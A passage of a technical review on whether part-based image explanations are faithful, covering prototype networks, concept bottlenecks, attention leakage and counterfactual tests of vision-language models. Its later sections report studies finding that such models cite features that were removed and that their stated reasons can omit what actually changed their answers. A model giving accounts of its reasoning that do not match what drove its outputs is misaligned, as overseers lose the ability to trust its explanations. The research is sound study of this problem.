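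A second response is to retrain the network on edited pictures so that they are no longer unfamiliar. ROAR does this after each stage of deletion. But each explanation method then gets its own retrained network, and none of these is the network that was originally explained. The shape of a deleted region can also reveal the class, because a retrained network can learn to use the outline of a beak-shaped hole.

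Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth reduced both problems in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They divided each picture into a grid of 16 patches, blanked out one random patch in half of the training pictures, and briefly retrained each network once. Because the blank patch's position was random, it couldn't reveal the class. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact pictures hardly changed, from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its output stayed much closer to the original network's than a VGG-16's was. The choice of fill also mattered much less. The ranking of methods with a black fill correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and at 0.96 with the ranking for blur.

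This solution works for square patches but not for parts. Hesse and colleagues point out that masks that follow the content of a picture could reveal the class again. When testing a part-based explanation on photographs, researchers therefore have to choose between removing exactly the part and being sure that the mask reveals nothing. The test by Hesse and colleagues also removes only one patch at a time, so it can't detect interactions between patches.

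The third approach is to use synthetic pictures such as FunnyBirds, which solve both problems but look like cartoons. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures and found little difference in the results. This is mildly reassuring, but networks trained on real birds may learn cues that are missing from the synthetic pictures.

The newest approach uses an image generator to fill the gap with something that could plausibly be there. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes earlier work that filled in object parts this way and got more consistent evaluations of heat maps. The method in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) instead repaints the important regions to match the classifier's second-choice class. It repaints at most half of the picture, because beyond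 that the generator often adds another object. It also leaves out classes that the generator can't draw well, especially fine-grained ones, so it would be hard to use for the species in CUB.

A plausible fill can also put back the evidence it was supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an explanation correctly highlights the snow, the generator will replace it with more snow. The classifier's score won't fall, so a faithful explanation will fail the test. Removing a part carries a similar risk, since the most plausible thing to paint on the front of a sparrow's head is a beak.

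Even a test with natural-looking pictures becomes less informative once people design explanations to pass it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* presents a method that directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve directly, then examines the network's internal computation behind the resulting score. A high insertion score shows that the pixels kept in the picture are enough to produce the answer, but the network may compute that answer differently than it did for the whole picture.

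## Do existing part-based explanations pass these tests?

Most published part-based explanations fail at least one of these tests. Researchers first found problems in prototype networks and concept bottlenecks, often by altering images in ways that should not have changed the explanation. They have since traced much of the trouble to how networks mix information between regions of an image.

### Matches that people would not call similar

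A ProtoPNet explanation encourages viewers to assume that patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* with three ProtoPNets trained on CUB. They took pictures in which a prototype matched a sensible region, such as a bird's head, and added noise chosen to weaken that match and strengthen one elsewhere. The noise was too faint for people to see, changing no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. In one example, the network still named the right species but matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had originally given the head.

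Their other experiment replaced the specially designed noise with ordinary JPEG compression. They saved the pictures of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality files and trained the network on the mixture, as might happen if a dataset came from several sources. When they replaced a compressed test picture with the original, the score of its best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although the two pictures looked almost the same. Accuracy also fell. The network therefore relied partly on traces of compression, but its explanations showed only matching pieces of birds.

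The JPEG result is the more serious problem for faithfulness, because the explanation left out something that affected the decision. In the stomach example, the network did calculate a high score for that region, so the explanation was arithmetically correct, but the score didn't mean what a viewer would assume. Hoffmann and colleagues considered the result with designed noise unsurprising, since such noise was already known to fool neural networks. They presented their work as a call for caution and did not dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

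### Pixels outside the box

Even when a prototype matches the right part, its score may depend on other parts of the picture. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this on CUB in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test picture, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then altered only pixels outside the box, searching for the changes that would lower the score most. If the score depended only on pixels inside the box, it would stay the same.

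They tested ProtoPNet and three later prototype networks. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, ProtoPool uses fewer prototypes, and TesNet measures similarity differently. The table gives the average drop in the prototype's score and the accuracy before and after the changes, first for the original networks and then for versions trained with a remedy.

| Network | Fall in score | Accuracy | Fall in score with remedy | Accuracy with remedy |
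|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% to 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5% to 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% to 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% to 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% to 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9% to 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% to 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6% to 81.5% |

The fall in accuracy is hard to interpret, because the area outside one prototype's box can contain regions that other prototypes match. Damaging those regions could cause errors even in a network without leakage. The fall in the prototype's own score is better evidence of leakage, but it is close to a worst case. An ordinary change of background would probably lower the score less.

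To reduce this leakage, Sacha and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They ran each picture through the network twice, once unaltered and once with everything outside a prototype's region masked, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training pictures. ProtoPNet lost no accuracy on unaltered pictures with this training, so much of its leakage was avoidable. TesNet did best with the random rectangles alone.

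### Prototypes that move between parts

A prototype should also refer to the same part from one picture to the next. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) tested this using CUB, which marks the positions of 15 body parts in its pictures. They put a box of 72 by 72 pixels around each prototype's best match and recorded which parts were inside. They called a prototype consistent if the same part was inside the box in at least 80% of the test pictures of its species. A prototype whose box contained the eye in nine pictures out of ten would pass, but one whose box contained the eye in five and the wing in the other five would fail.

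Only 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed, depending on the underlying network. TesNet scored between 46.8% and 63.1%, and Huang and colleagues' own network between 56.5% and 72.0%. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports further gains of 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points over earlier methods on four underlying networks. Prototypes have become more consistent, but many still match different parts in different images.

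Huang and colleagues suggest that similar species are one cause. A prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing has to give a low score to the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow, and this conflict disturbs the matching. Their network reduces the conflict by letting each prototype contribute only to the score for its own species.

Consistency helps readers, who need "head" to mean the same thing each time, but it doesn't establish faithfulness. A prototype whose box always landed on the head would be rated perfectly consistent even if its score depended on the branch under the bird.

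### Named concepts that carry other information

In a concept bottleneck, people choose the concept names in advance, but a score labelled "black bill" can still contain other information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) connects this leakage to soft labels, which are scores such as 0.91 instead of a yes or no. For example, a network might give "black bill" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. Both scores mean the bill is probably black. But if the second stage receives the exact numbers, it can use the difference to tell crows from blackbirds, and the explanation will attribute the choice to the black bill.

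*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found that when the two stages learn together, the model learns information about the species before it reaches the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues then found leakage in the sequential version, where the second stage learns from the first stage's predictions. The independent version is safer because its second stage learns only from correct yes-or-no labels, so it can't learn a code hidden in the decimals of those predictions.

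However, the independent version doesn't guarantee that a concept score is based on the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps for both the joint and the independent versions. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) shows similar heat maps for a sparrow's brown upperparts, striped breast and short bill.

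Heat maps alone are weak evidence, since they often fail faithfulness tests too. But the results make sense, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same training labels. A network could therefore get leg colour right even when the legs were hidden in the picture. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports a similar problem with chest X-rays, where the heat maps for all the concepts were very similar when the labels applied to whole classes.

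*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) is also about whether a concept depends on the region it names. Aniraj and colleagues discuss this kind of evidence and note that features outside the bill may heavily influence a prediction of "has a black bill".

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe one remedy from Havasi and colleagues (2022), who added a side channel for information that the named concepts miss. Havasi and colleagues also had the model predict the concepts one after another, so that each prediction could take account of earlier ones. But people can't easily interpret the side channel or separate its contents from the concepts.

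Researchers still disagree about how harmful leakage is, as the titles of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicate. Extra information may well make a classifier more accurate, but an explanation that attributes this information to the bill is still wrong about its source.

### How attention spreads information

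Vision transformers make the problem worse because their design encourages regions to share information. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small square patches and represents each one as a vector. In every layer, attention adds a weighted mixture of information from the other patches. In simplified form, the new vector for patch $i$ is

$$t_i' = t_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information from patch $j$ and $a_{ij}$ is its weight. After one layer, the vector for a beak patch may contain a little information about the legs. In the next layer, other patches can pick up that information from the beak. After many layers, each vector can reflect the whole bird. An explanation that highlights the beak then shows the location of the vector, not the source of its information.

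Aniraj and colleagues measured the effect by comparing two ways of isolating a part. Late masking runs the whole picture through the network and then averages the vectors at the part's location, much as most part-based methods do. Early masking blocks attention between parts in every layer, so a part's features depend only on its own patches.

They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict attributes from the features of each part. For wing colour, for instance, they compared how well the wing's features worked with how well the features of other parts worked. The difference is the part specificity:

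$$\text{PS} = \text{mAP}_{\text{right part}} - \text{mAP}_{\text{other parts}}$$

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how reliably the classifier ranks pictures with an attribute above pictures without it. A value near zero means that the wrong part is almost as informative as the right one. This could happen without leakage, because a bird's head and wings often have related colours. Early masking is a useful comparison because it preserves these correlations but prevents the parts from exchanging information.

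The table gives results for four of the networks. DINOv3 is a successor to DINOv2, and MAE is another network trained on unlabelled pictures. The faces come from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
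| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking raised part specificity in every network, by a factor of about 4 to 15 for faces but only 1.2 to 3.7 for birds. This is probably because a bird's head is good evidence of what its wings look like, while wearing a hat is weak evidence of whether a person is smiling. CUB is therefore a poor dataset for detecting leakage, since even a properly isolated head provides evidence about the rest of the bird.

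With chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues checked whether the region that best predicted a medical finding overlapped the area that radiologists had outlined. For a network designed for X-rays, the two overlapped 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking. They also trained a two-stage model that first finds the parts and then processes each separately. Its best version reached 76%, compared with 58% for the single-stage model. But another version, which separated the parts just as strictly, reached only 56%, so isolating the parts stops the leak but doesn't ensure that the model finds the right region.

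These experiments show what information a part's features contain, but not how much an existing classifier relies on the information that leaked into them.

### The isolation audit

Tomczyk and colleagues designed an audit to measure this reliance. They call an explanation region-faithful if the evidence it attributes to a region comes from that region alone. To test a classifier, they process each region from its explanation separately, removing all other patches before the first layer. The classifier, with its weights unchanged, then classifies the image from these separately processed regions. If its explanations were region-faithful, its accuracy would not change.

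They also measure leakage by editing the picture. Let $e_n(x)$ be the evidence that the classifier credits to region $n$ in picture $x$. Let $x_n$ be the picture with every other region removed, and $x_{-n}$ the picture with only region $n$ removed. If $E$ is the total evidence credited to all the regions of the unedited picture, ignoring plus and minus signs, the audit calculates cross-part conflation and retained evidence as follows:

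$$\text{cross} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_n \big|e_n(x) - e_n(x_n)\big|, \qquad \text{retained} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_n \big|e_n(x_{-n})\big|$$

Suppose an explanation has a single region, the head, with a score of 10 points. When the researchers remove everything else, the head's score falls by 3 points to 7, so the conflation is 30%. When they remove only the head, the place where it was still scores 8 points, so the retained evidence is 80%. If the original score had been a simple sum of 7 points from the head and 3 from elsewhere, removing the head would have left 3. The classifier seems able to get much of the same evidence from either the head or the rest of the image.

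Tomczyk and colleagues audited six classifiers. Three of them, ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT, match image regions to prototypes. The audited version of ProtoPNet used a small vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. PDiscoFormer finds a fixed set of parts without part labels, and a method by Zhu and colleagues compares parts with prototypes derived from a large pretrained network. SOP ("sum of parts") selects groups of features in each picture, processes the groups separately and adds up their scores.

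The table gives the results on CUB. The last two columns come from 200 test pictures in which the researchers replaced the removed regions with the mean colour.

| Method | Original accuracy | Isolated | Isolated and retrained | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
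| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% |

Isolation lowered accuracy by 33 to 82 percentage points for every method except SOP. The researchers also repeated the picture edits with blur and noise in place of the mean colour. Across all three fills, 8% to 52% of the evidence that these five methods credited to a part changed when the other parts were removed. The figures depended on the fill; for PDiscoFormer, conflation was 42.8% with the mean colour but 21.0% with blur.

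Retained evidence is harder to interpret because it doesn't measure leakage alone. A blurred head still has some of its colours, and a classifier may draw some evidence even from a blank region. The classifier that Tomczyk and colleagues built to prevent leakage still retained 5.9% of its evidence with the mean colour and 18.8% with blur. These amounts are too small to explain the 66% to 86% that the five leaking methods retained with the mean colour.

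### What the drop in accuracy means

The fall in accuracy under isolation exaggerates how much these classifiers depend on evidence from elsewhere. They were trained on vectors that had mixed freely, and a part processed by itself produces vectors unlike any in their training data. As with painting over a beak, the unfamiliar input might cause mistakes even if the part contained all the evidence the classifiers needed.

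Tomczyk and colleagues therefore also retrained the last layers of each classifier with the regions isolated. PDiscoFormer's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 85.1%, close to its original 88.8%. Its parts evidently contain nearly enough information to identify the birds, so much of the original drop probably came from unfamiliar input. Retraining can't establish exactly how much, because it changes the model. The original may have relied on leaked evidence that the retrained version learned not to use.

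Retraining may also have improved the classifiers for reasons unrelated to isolation. After isolation and retraining, PDiscoFormer's score rose from 50.6% to 84.7% on a dataset of aircraft and from 85.6% to 88.1% on cars. Isolation removes information, so it should not have raised the scores by itself. The researchers used whichever training procedure worked better, the method's own or theirs, so the original versions may not have had the best training.

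ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT recovered much less of their original accuracy. Their highlighted regions don't seem to contain enough evidence to support it, at least when only the last layers are retrained. ProtoViT's choice of regions is part of the problem. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the larger parts from their own method, its accuracy on CUB was 44.8%.

SOP shows that a classifier can avoid most leakage and still give poor explanations. The researchers compared the contribution each explanation claimed for a part with the effect of removing that part from the picture. SOP had a rank correlation of only 0.04, lower than any of the methods that leaked heavily, so knowing how much a part was said to contribute was almost no help in predicting what would happen without it. One possible reason is that SOP chooses its groups afresh for each picture, so removing some pixels may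 lead it to use different groups.

### A classifier built from isolated parts

IsoPartFormer, Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier that adds up terms for parts and pairs of parts, prevents leakage by keeping the parts separate from the start. It first separates the bird from the background, then divides it into up to six parts, which it learns without part labels. Learning them together with 16 smaller sub-parts, each belonging to one larger part, makes the divisions match bird anatomy more closely.

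Each part then goes through a large DINOv2 network alone. The first 36 of its 40 layers stay fixed, and the last four learn to work with isolated parts. To let parts interact, the method takes the output of the fixed layers for two parts and passes it through the last four layers together. Every species has a prototype for each part and each pair, and the species' logit is

$$z_c = \sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big) + \sum_{(u,v)} \frac{s'}{|\mathcal{E}|}\big(\cos(f_{uv}, Q_{c,uv}) - 1\big)$$

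The first sum is over parts and the second is over pairs. The cosine measures the similarity between a part's features $f_k$ and the prototype $P_{ck}$ for species $c$, and does the same for pairs. The weight $w_k$ is the share of the bird that part $k$ covers, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales.

A cosine is never above 1, so every term is either zero or a penalty for differing from the species' prototype. The species with the smallest total penalty wins. Suppose the head covers 30% of the bird, $s$ is 20, and the head's cosine with the winning species is 0.9. The head's term is then $20 \times 0.3 \times (0.9 - 1) = -0.6$. If its terms for the three runners-up average −1.5, the head contributes 0.9 points in the winner's favour. Adding these differences for all parts and pairs gives the winner's exact lead over the average of the three runners-up.

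Keeping the parts separate reduces accuracy somewhat. IsoPartFormer identified 91.9% of the birds in CUB, compared with 92.6% for the same model with full attention. Across birds, aircraft and cars, and two sizes of underlying network, the drop was 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. On CUB, both sizes of IsoPartFormer were more accurate than all six audited methods in their original form. The larger version has a much bigger underlying network than any of them, but the smaller one, with 90.7%, narrowly beat the method by Zhu and colleagues, which uses a network of the same size.

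IsoPartFormer's explanations were also much better at predicting the effect of removing a part. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. IsoPartFormer also did better on deletion and insertion curves, but by a smaller margin. Removing parts in the order given by its explanations beat a random order by 15.7 points, compared with 12.0 for PDiscoFormer.

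Comparing versions of the same model gives the clearest evidence that isolation itself helps. With a fixed underlying network, isolating the parts raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85. When the last layers were also trained on the bird pictures, the correlation in this comparison was 0.90 for the isolated model but only 0.31 for the model trained with full attention. This ordinary training made the model slightly more accurate but its explanations much less faithful.

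These results come from a single preprint that introduced both the model and part of the test it passes. Any classifier that meets the preprint's definition of region-faithfulness has zero cross-part conflation, so IsoPartFormer's perfect score on conflation follows from its design. The removal test is more independent, since it applies to any method. But it still suits a model that adds up separate terms, because removing a part directly changes only that part's term and the terms for pairs that include it. A test by other researchers on FunnyBirds, where software can remove a part cleanly, would be more convincing.

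The parts may also be less isolated than the definition implies. The method draws their outlines using features from a network that processes the whole picture, so an outline could carry information about the rest of the bird. The weight $w_k$ also depends on the size of the whole bird. The outlines and weights carry much less information than full attention would, but each term depends only on its own pixels only once the outlines are fixed.

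The pair terms don't fully solve the problem of relations either. The method centres each part in the grid before it enters the network. As Tomczyk and colleagues describe the calculation, a pair therefore contains no direct information about where one part lies relative to the other. IsoPartFormer might still distinguish a cup from a bucket because the handle curves in a different direction. But a large contribution from "body and handle" would not mean that the classifier had used the handle's position.

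## When a vision-language model names parts, did those parts decide its answer?

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and produce text. When asked why a photograph shows a hen, such a model can mention the red comb, the short beak and the feathers, much as a person would. ProtoPNet's explanation contains the scores that the network added up, but a vision-language model produces its reasons the same way as its label, by choosing likely words one after another. Its reasons are therefore not a record of how it calculated the label. It has learned from a lot of text about hens, so it could mention a comb without detecting one in the picture. It could also detect the comb but choose the label "hen" because of the farmyard behind the bird.

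### Finding the parts

*PARTONOMY* (Blume, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the parts they name. Its main set has 1,068 pictures of 534 kinds of object, many of them specialised, such as agricultural aeroplanes and banana boats. For each question, a model picks one of five answers and outlines the parts in the picture. The wrong answers are hard to rule out because they add, remove or replace parts in the correct list, and the new parts come from similar objects.

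In some questions, the model lists an object's visible parts. In others, it compares the object with another kind of thing and chooses either the parts they share or the parts that only the pictured object has. In the rest, it chooses the parts and then the object, or the reverse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models, the last of which Blume and colleagues built. Guessing would give 20%.

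| Task | LISA-13B | PixelLM-13B | GLaMM | PLUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the parts | 21.9% | 35.0% | 48.6% | 60.2% |
| Choose the shared parts | 47.9% | 46.1% | 32.3% | 26.6% |
| Choose the parts the other lacks | 24.5% | 35.8% | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| Parts first: parts | 25.0% | 33.2% | 20.1% | 58.6% |
| Parts first: object | 65.4% | 60.4% | 62.6% | 71.5% |
| Object first: object | 58.0% | 41.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% |
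| Object first: parts | 27.2% | 57.9% | 24.1% | 70.9% |

When LISA chose the parts first, it got the parts right 25% of the time and the object right 65% of the time. So in at least 40% of cases, it named the right object after choosing a wrong list of parts. Many of those lists were only slightly wrong, but LISA didn't need exactly the right parts to name the object correctly.

All four models identified the object more often when they chose the parts first, by 7 to 19 percentage points. Reasoning about parts may help, but every answer option is close to the true list, so a model could also infer an agricultural aeroplane from a phrase like "spraying rig" without the picture.

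The outlines were poor. Blume and colleagues scored them by intersection over union, the overlap measure that Mu and Andreas used for neurons. On the listing task, the average score over all parts was between 5.3% and 14.5%, partly because some models often drew no outline. Training on similar questions raised the scores to between 33.6% and 36.8%, but three of the four models became worse at choosing the right list, with PLUM's accuracy falling from 60.2% to 42.1%. Naming parts and locating them therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. These were research models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show what the systems of late 2026 can do.

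### Counting an extra leg

A model can answer many questions about parts from general knowledge. Nearly every dog has four legs, so the answer "four" doesn't show that the model counted them. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) therefore altered familiar things so that the usual answer was wrong. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also changed the number of stripes, circles or points in well-known logos, and altered flags, chessboards and other patterns.

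Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about the unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 2.1% for animals, 6.1% for logos and 17.1% across all seven kinds of picture. About three-quarters of their answers matched what people would expect of the familiar version.

The models' vision encoders, which process the picture, probably did not cause the errors. Vo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoders' internal activity, and these counted legs with 95% accuracy. The information about the extra leg was available but had little effect on the answer.

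Newer models still make this mistake. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and a rabbit with four ears, and tested 16 models on them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the mistakes on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. People scored 98.9% and 97.5% by majority vote of 25 people per picture, so one person would probably do slightly worse.

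The rise from 2.1% to 49.5% doesn't measure progress, because the pictures differ and Alzahrani and colleagues offered four answers to choose from. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, counted correctly 15.1% of the time on another set of altered pictures, compared with 93.2% on the originals. Counting is also harder than noticing that a part is present, which is all that most explanations require. On the benchmark's questions about whether something was present, GPT-5's accuracy fell less, from 97.1% to 57.7%.

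Alzahrani and colleagues found that models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones. The models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. This is a particular problem for part-based explanations, because it suggests that a model may cite a leg that isn't there.

The models seem to recognise the animal and then recall what it normally has. Calling a parrot "the animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name didn't trigger the mistake. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and so did warning the models that some pictures were altered. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering raised accuracy by 3.8 points. The researchers otherwise switched reasoning off and did not test the companies' strongest models, so the best systems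 of 2026 may do better than these averages.

Training on specific parts also helps, but mainly with those parts. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), training on simple drawings of animals with different numbers of legs raised two small models' scores on the animals in Vo and colleagues' test from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Improvement on the test's other material was smaller and less consistent.

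### Scoring a list of features

Even a model that detects every part it names might not use those parts to choose the label. One way to make it use them is to calculate the label from the words of the explanation. Menon and Vondrick (2022) proposed such a method, classification by description, in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*. They began by noting that a person who recognises a hen might justify this by naming its beak or describing its feathers.

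In their method, the language model GPT-3 lists visual features for each category, and CLIP measures how well each feature fits the picture. The score for category $c$ and picture $x$ is the average fit:

$$s(c,x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} \phi(d,x)$$

Here $D(c)$ is the list of features for the category and $\phi(d,x)$ is the fit between feature $d$ and the picture. The category with the highest score wins, and the explanation shows the fit of each feature. This was more accurate than giving CLIP only the category names, by 3.2 to 4.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.4 to 1.8 points on CUB. Menon and Vondrick called the method "explainable by construction", because the features' scores produce the label.

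However, CLIP receives each feature in a phrase that also names the category, such as "hen, which has a beak". The name is included because a feature's meaning can depend on the category, as a long tail on a mouse is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. The category name can therefore affect every score. In a simplified, invented example, "hen" contributes 0.25 to each score, while the beak adds 0.02 and the feathers add 0.03. The explanation would give the beak 0.27 and the feathers 0.28, although most of both scores came from the name.

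*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the features' meaning mattered by replacing the features with random words or strings of characters. Across eight datasets, CLIP's average accuracy was 57.34% with category names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's features and 58.57% with the random text. On CUB, the figures were 51.28%, 52.47% and 52.38%. The researchers' explanation is that CLIP's representation of a category varies with the wording of the phrase, so averaging over many wordings gives a more reliable estimate, whether the added text is meaningful or random.

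The real features weren't completely redundant, since average accuracy rose from 59.47% to 60.21% when Roth and colleagues added them to phrases that already contained random text and a broad term such as "bird". They suspected that much of the features' effect was still a kind of structured noise. Because the averages are so similar, the original gain in accuracy is no evidence that CLIP used the listed parts, although a beak may still have influenced the label of a particular picture.

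### Taking away the name

In *PEEB*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the same method more directly by giving each bird species the features of other species. Accuracy on CUB fell only from 53.8% to 52.9%. When they kept the correct features but removed the species names, it fell to 5.9%. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the features do contain some information, but most of the accuracy depended on the names. The method could therefore label a robin correctly while listing a gull's features.

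Pham and colleagues built their own classifier, PEEB, which never receives the species' names. GPT-4 describes 12 parts of each species, such as its throat and wings, and a detector locates the same parts in the picture. PEEB measures how well each located part matches its description and adds the 12 results to score the species. After training on a large collection of bird photographs, it correctly identified 64.3% of CUB's test birds. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among species, accuracy fell to 0.9%.

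People can also change PEEB's decisions by editing its text descriptions. PEEB labelled a picture of an eastern bluebird as an indigo bunting because the bluebird wasn't on its list of species. The researchers copied the bunting's 12 descriptions, rewrote those for the throat and wings to fit the bluebird, and added the edited set as a new species. PEEB then labelled the picture correctly without further training.

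This shows that PEEB's answers depend on the descriptions, which is a clear improvement on classification by description, but it doesn't show that PEEB matches the description of the wings only with evidence from the wings. PEEB distinguishes species only by their descriptions, so shuffling them would ruin its accuracy whichever regions of the picture it used. It also gets its representation of each part from a vision transformer that processes the whole picture, so it may have the same leakage as the image-only classifiers that Tomczyk and colleagues audited.

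Better descriptions wouldn't solve this problem, because even an accurate description of a part can have little influence on the label. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method that writes each category's description from ten photographs. GPT-3 had only the category's name, so using photographs should prevent some mistakes, such as GPT-3's description of a Vespa as a wasp.

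### Editing out the stated reason

Most vision-language models give their reasons in free text, with no score for each part. Researchers can still test these reasons by editing the picture, as they do with image classifiers. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and the positions of objects. The vision-language model answers a question and explains its answer. A language model then picks out up to two visual features from the explanation, and an image editor changes them one after the other. After each change, the vision-language model answers and explains again.

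In one example, a model supported its answer about a racket by citing the strings. The editor then replaced the strings with a solid surface like a table-tennis bat's. The model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

As in the removal tests on image classifiers, an unchanged answer can be correct. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen should still recognise it when the headlights are removed, but should stop citing the headlights. A language model therefore judges whether the new answer fits the edited picture and whether the new explanation relies only on things that are still visible. The tested model scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which instead checked whether the new explanation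 reflected the edit.

The average scores of six models ranged from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which is among the newest models. The scores depend somewhat on which language model chooses the features and judges the answers. When GPT-5.2 replaced the original one, Gemini's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54.

A low score is better evidence than a high one. A model that accurately described every picture would pass even if it made up its reasons afterwards, because the judge compares its replies with the edited picture, not with whatever produced the first answer. Ding and colleagues accept that passing doesn't prove faithfulness. A model can also fail for more than one reason. It may never have relied on the strings, or it may have relied on them but failed to notice that they were gone, as with the altered animals.

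### Reasons that the model leaves out

Ding and colleagues edit only the features that a model mentions, so their test can't reveal an influence that the explanation omits. People leave out influences too, as the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings did. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) presents a way to look for such omissions. A separate model chooses a small object in the picture, such as a backpack, without seeing the explanation, and an image editor removes it. The researchers then measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers change:

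$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

Here $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the removal. For example, if three answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 after, the shift is 0.4. The researchers also check whether the model's explanation for either the original or the edited picture mentions the object. Faithful explanations should mention objects with a large effect more often than objects with a small one. The main score, vCCT, is the correlation between the shift and whether either explanation mentions the object.

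A simpler score, vCT, counts a failure only when removing an object changes the most probable answer and the model never mentions that object, so high scores are easy to get. If removing the object changes the answer for 5 pictures out of 100, a model that never mentions it still scores 95%, and one that mentions everything in view would score 100%.

The researchers tested eight open models on more than 5,000 pairs of pictures. The models' explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal had greatly changed the probabilities, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal had hardly changed them. As a control, they ran pictures through the same editor without removing anything. This changed the answers less than removing an object did, so editing marks alone don't explain the results.

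They also compared explanations written before the answer with explanations written after it. Those written afterwards corresponded more closely to the objects that affected the answer, even though only reasoning that comes first can influence it. Ke and colleagues list transparency among the advantages of having a model write out its steps, but this result suggests that the reasons a model writes first are not necessarily the ones that affect its answer.

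This test removes whole objects from scenes, not parts from objects. To apply it to part-based reasons, researchers would also have to remove parts that the model didn't mention, such as a bird's wing when the model cited only the beak.

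## Do part-based explanations help people predict a model?

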